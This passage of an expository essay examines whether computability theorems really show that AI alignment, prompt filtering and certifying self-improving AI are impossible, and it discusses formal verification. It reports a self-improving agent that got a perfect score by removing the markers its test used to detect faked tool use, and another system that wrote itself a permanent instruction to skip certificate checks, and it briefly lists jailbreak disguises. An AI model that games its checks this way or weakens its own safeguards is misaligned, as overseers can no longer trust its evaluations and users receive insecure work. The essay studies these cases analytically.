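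One of their illustrations, the busy beaver, supports this reading. A busy beaver is a machine that writes the most symbols of all halting machines with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but that nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined which five-state machines halt and checked the result with the proof assistant Coq. Turing's theorem never implied that those 40 machines could not be analyzed, though some six-state machines pose much harder problems.

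### Blocked prompts and chains of supervisors

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers the rules that companies use to block certain prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot. A checker accepts a statement if it can verify a proof of it. Vassilev adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Choose a number n, and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts.
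2. Write a program that searches for a blocked prompt x together with a proof, acceptable to the checker, that the statement is true of x. The program prints the first such x that it finds.
3. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would print x, so the statement about x would be false. A checker that accepts only truths therefore never accepts such a proof.

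So there are truths about blocked prompts that the checker cannot verify. These truths are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, not about whether the rules forbid the prompt, so Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any set of rules doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is to block every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple text search enforces the policy perfectly.

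That policy would be bad because it would block history questions and miss harmful requests that avoid the word. Vassilev lists many ways to disguise a request, including poetry, role play and pictures made of keyboard characters. These examples show how hard it is to write rules that match what people want to block, a difficulty that doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

In the paper on self-modifying systems, Gumbau Mezquita treats alignment as a property of what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no verifier can check it for all programs. According to the paper, restricting attention to finite computers doesn't help, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the sentences of a simple logical language that are true in every finite structure. So no procedure can decide for every safety property whether it holds on all finite hardware.

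Trakhtenbrot's theorem has the same limitation as Rice's. It rules out a method that works for every sentence, but people can still prove that a particular sentence is true in every finite structure. For example, computer scientists routinely prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that one AI cannot certify another. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks will miss something, while an equally capable one needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. To show that weak supervisors fail, Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that check a program's outputs on finitely many inputs. For any such verifier, someone can write a program that behaves correctly on those inputs and badly on all others.

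This is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but a verifier can also read the code. Reading a one-line program that always prints 0 is enough to know what it does on infinitely many inputs. A small program can also check a proof that only a much more capable system could have found. The chain of supervisors can therefore end with a proof checker simple enough for people to examine.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification also doesn't extend to programs already known to be safe, although the paper concludes that it does. In the paper's example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and each change removes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether it is.

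### A candidate that is good only if the certifier rejects it

An AI that improves itself needs a way to decide which changes to accept. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a certifier V, a total computable procedure that takes the current program p and a candidate q and approves or rejects replacing p with q. They give a program a score of 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A certifier is sound if it approves only candidates that raise the score, and complete if it approves every candidate that raises the score.

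Their first theorem is that no certifier is both sound and complete. The proof constructs a candidate that consults the certifier:

1. Suppose that V is sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so its score is 0.
2. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own code and, on input 0, runs V on p and q. If V approves q, then q outputs 0. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1.
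3. V always reaches a verdict, so q always halts.
4. If V approves q, then q outputs 0 and its score is 0. This is no improvement on p, so V is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and its score is 1. This is an improvement on p, so V is not complete.

Both verdicts contradict the assumption, so no such V exists. The program q resembles the contrarian program C, which did the opposite of whatever a predictor predicted. The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof, which they checked in Lean, adds an explicit candidate that exploits the certifier.

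Wrongly rejecting q is a less serious mistake than wrongly approving it. If V rejects q, the AI misses an improvement, but it can get the same improvement from a one-line program that prints 1, which V can safely approve. On input 0, the rejected q does nothing more than that program does.

Moser and colleagues prove that no program can always succeed even at the seemingly easier task of searching for an improvement. Such a searcher receives the code of a program that generates a list of proposals, and must return an improvement from the list if there is one. The proof constructs a generator whose first proposal, q, runs the searcher on that generator. Every other proposal is the old program p. If the searcher picks q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If the searcher doesn't pick q, then q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, so the searcher has missed it. The searcher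 can't return the one-line program instead, because it must choose from the list. The people who build the system, however, can discard a generator whose proposals run their searcher.

Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a certifier flips coins and gives the right verdict with probability at least two thirds for every pair of programs. If it halts however the coins land, only finitely many sequences of flips are possible for each pair. A deterministic program could go through them all, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve the candidate if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete certifier, which the theorem rules out.

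Keeping the certifier's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. An AI that proposes many changes may also learn to predict the certifier's verdicts from its earlier verdicts.

### Limits on time and on the number of proposals

The guarantees hold again if the score has a time limit. Let the bounded score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can consider a fixed number of proposals, give the generator a limited time to produce each one, and run each candidate for T steps. It returns the first candidate with a higher bounded score than the current program. This searcher always finishes, and any candidate it returns is an improvement on the bounded score. If the generator produces an improvement in time among the proposals considered, the searcher will find one.

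The candidate q is no longer a problem. It has to run the searcher, which runs each candidate for up to T steps, so q cannot finish within T steps and its bounded score is 0.

Moser and colleagues extend this result to agents that act in an environment. They assume a limited number of rounds, finitely many possible actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing time, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. A program can then calculate the agent's expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. With ten possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there could be 10<sup>20</sup> histories, so the calculation may be possible only in principle.

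Even when the calculation is practical, the guarantee covers only the bounded score. Suppose that a benchmark has six tasks and a time limit, and that the original program solves all six tasks but always too late. Each change speeds up the program on one task and breaks it on another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
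| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each time, the certifier correctly reports that the benchmark score has gone up, but after three changes the program has lost half of its abilities. Self-reference plays no part, since none of these programs uses the certifier. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically testing again with a longer time limit. That would expose the losses in this example but miss any that appear only beyond the longer limit.

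Something similar happens in practice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score a system uses to accept its own changes can rise while an outside measure of correctness falls.

### Programs that people can verify

Builders don't need a procedure that works for every program, or even for every candidate someone might propose. They can choose a program they understand and turn down a good one if they can't tell that it is good.

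Alfonseca and colleagues write that anyone judging whether machines are harmful must, at best, accept a small but positive error rate. But a checker can avoid approving harmful machines if it approves a program only when it has a valid proof of safety. Its only errors will then be rejections of harmless programs. Some programming languages already work this way. Coq's language accepts a function only if a simple check shows that it will halt, so it rejects some functions that would halt.

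In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned. They recommend building models from parts with proved properties, and combining the parts only in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a filter that works with any model that always halts. A second program checks each output before anyone sees it. If it rejects an output, the system sends a fixed harmless reply instead.

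The model has to halt because the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A language model meets this condition if it stops after a fixed number of words. But an agent that calls the model in a loop might run forever, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state.

They published a later version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), but halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For example, a program could take any even number greater than 2 and check whether it is the sum of two primes. This program always halts, and Goldbach's conjecture is that it always answers "yes". No procedure can settle this kind of question for every program that always halts. The inputs must also be limited. If every input is 100 bits long, a program could in principle check all 2<sup>100</sup>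 of them, though no real computer would finish. The filter avoids this problem because it checks only the outputs that occur.

Engineers have proved important properties of some real systems for every possible input:

| System | What engineers proved | What the proof assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Execution cluster of Intel's Core i7, the part of the chip that carries out its basic instructions | The circuit design gives the specified result for every instruction | That the specification is right and the rest of the chip sends valid signals; manufacturing faults |
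| seL4, the core of an operating system | The C code does what its specification requires | That the hardware and start-up code work; leaks of information through timing |
| CompCert, a program that translates C into assembly code | The translation behaves as the original program prescribes | Whether the original program does what its author wanted; the later step from assembly to machine code |

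Intel's verification team, led by Roope Kaivola, spent about twenty person-years verifying the execution cluster. The team relied on proof and dropped the usual programme of tests for that part of the chip. The seL4 team found 16 defects in its C code by testing, and the proof then uncovered another 144. The original proof, from 2009, assumed that the C compiler was correct, but the team later removed this assumption for some processors by extending the proof to the compiled code. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in all of them, but none in the parts of CompCert that had been proved correct.

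Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss this kind of verification for superintelligence because it works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak, because seL4 is written in C, which is such a language. The seL4 proof also covers every sequence of requests that other programs might make, including malicious ones.

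The point about the world is stronger. A proof about code shows that a machine is safe in the world only if the proof's assumptions about the world are true, and a proof for an AI with a very broad task would need many such assumptions. Size also makes verification harder. The verified part of seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, while the behaviour of a large AI model depends on billions of learned numbers whose roles people mostly don't understand. Nobody has verified such a model against a requirement as broad as doing no harm. These are good reasons to expect verification to be extremely difficult, but they don't follow from Rice's theorem.

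### Defining "safe"

Proving that a system is safe requires a definition of safety. Intel's engineers could state exactly what it means to add two numbers correctly, but nobody has a comparably exact definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the problem by including a harmful operation in the machine's language. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty with their filter.

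Defining "safe" would remain a problem even if every question about a program's behaviour were decidable. Suppose that a chatbot can answer only 100 fixed questions, each with a fixed reply. A short table lists everything it will ever do, so every question about its behaviour is decidable. People could still disagree about whether its reply to a question about sleeping pills is safe, because that depends on who reads it and which risks are acceptable. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, nobody could determine whether a chatbot was safe until somebody had defined "safe".

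Narrower requirements are much easier to define. "Never opens a network connection" and "never spends more than $100 without approval" are precise enough for a proof. Meeting them would prevent some kinds of harm, but a system that met both could still give dangerous medical advice.

### Changing on proof and changing after tests

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that changes itself only when it has proved that the change is worth making. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. One part of the program searches for a proof that making a certain change now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, and the program makes the change as soon as it finds one. The proof has to account for the possibility that further searching would lead to an even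 better change.

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. It may miss good changes, however. Moser and colleagues prove that under their simple score, any certifier that relies on proofs in a fixed sound system misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that q improves on p, one has to prove that p does not output 1. If p runs forever, the system may be unable to prove this. A builder can avoid these cases by starting from a program that visibly halts with output 0, since a record of the new program's run then proves any improvement. (A Gödel machine that wants to replace its proof searcher with an equally strong one also faces the Löbian obstacle.)

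*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper by Ren, Chen, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling for self-improvement. Current systems are much less strict. They let a language model propose changes to an agent's instructions, memory, tools or code, and keep the changes that do well. Ren and colleagues say these agents are moving from research prototypes into ordinary use.

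The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds directly on the Gödel machine but replaces proofs with tests. It edits the code of a programming agent, tries each new version on programming tasks, and keeps a growing collection of versions to build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. No one could have proved in advance that these edits would help, because their effect depended on how a language model would respond to them.

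The same project also showed how tests can mislead. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect the pretence. This version only had to change something the certifier depended on, and didn't need to run the certifier or contain its own code, as q does.

Newer systems can also revise the procedure they use to improve themselves. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno on one such system, Hyperagents. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with security certificates that were not issued by a recognised authority. In response, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks, which confirm that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary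 tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean practice tasks. Pu and colleagues find that research on such systems concentrates on gains in ability and less often examines whether the systems still meet safety requirements after they change.

A system could combine the two methods by using tests to judge whether a change is useful and requiring a proof that it respects certain fixed rules, such as always keeping certificate checks on. A proof that the checks stay on would be far easier to find than a proof that the agent had become a better programmer, and requiring one would have blocked the inherited instruction.

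### Human reviewers face the same theorem

Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't apply to a certifier that consults a person, because it is not a total computable procedure. But a reviewer is such a procedure if she always reaches a verdict by a deadline and some program could in principle reproduce her reasoning. There is then a program that computes her verdict on it by simulating her, and turns out badly if she approves it and well if she rejects it, so she can't judge it correctly. She can protect herself by rejecting every program she doesn't understand, and here she would lose only an improvement she could get from a simpler program.

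As Alfonseca and colleagues pointed out in 2016, people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, since ordinary programs don't look for ways around their reviewers.

When people need more than ordinary confidence in a program, they can choose one that they are able to check. For example, before the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998, its engineers wrote the safety-critical software in a form suited to proof and proved that it met its specification.
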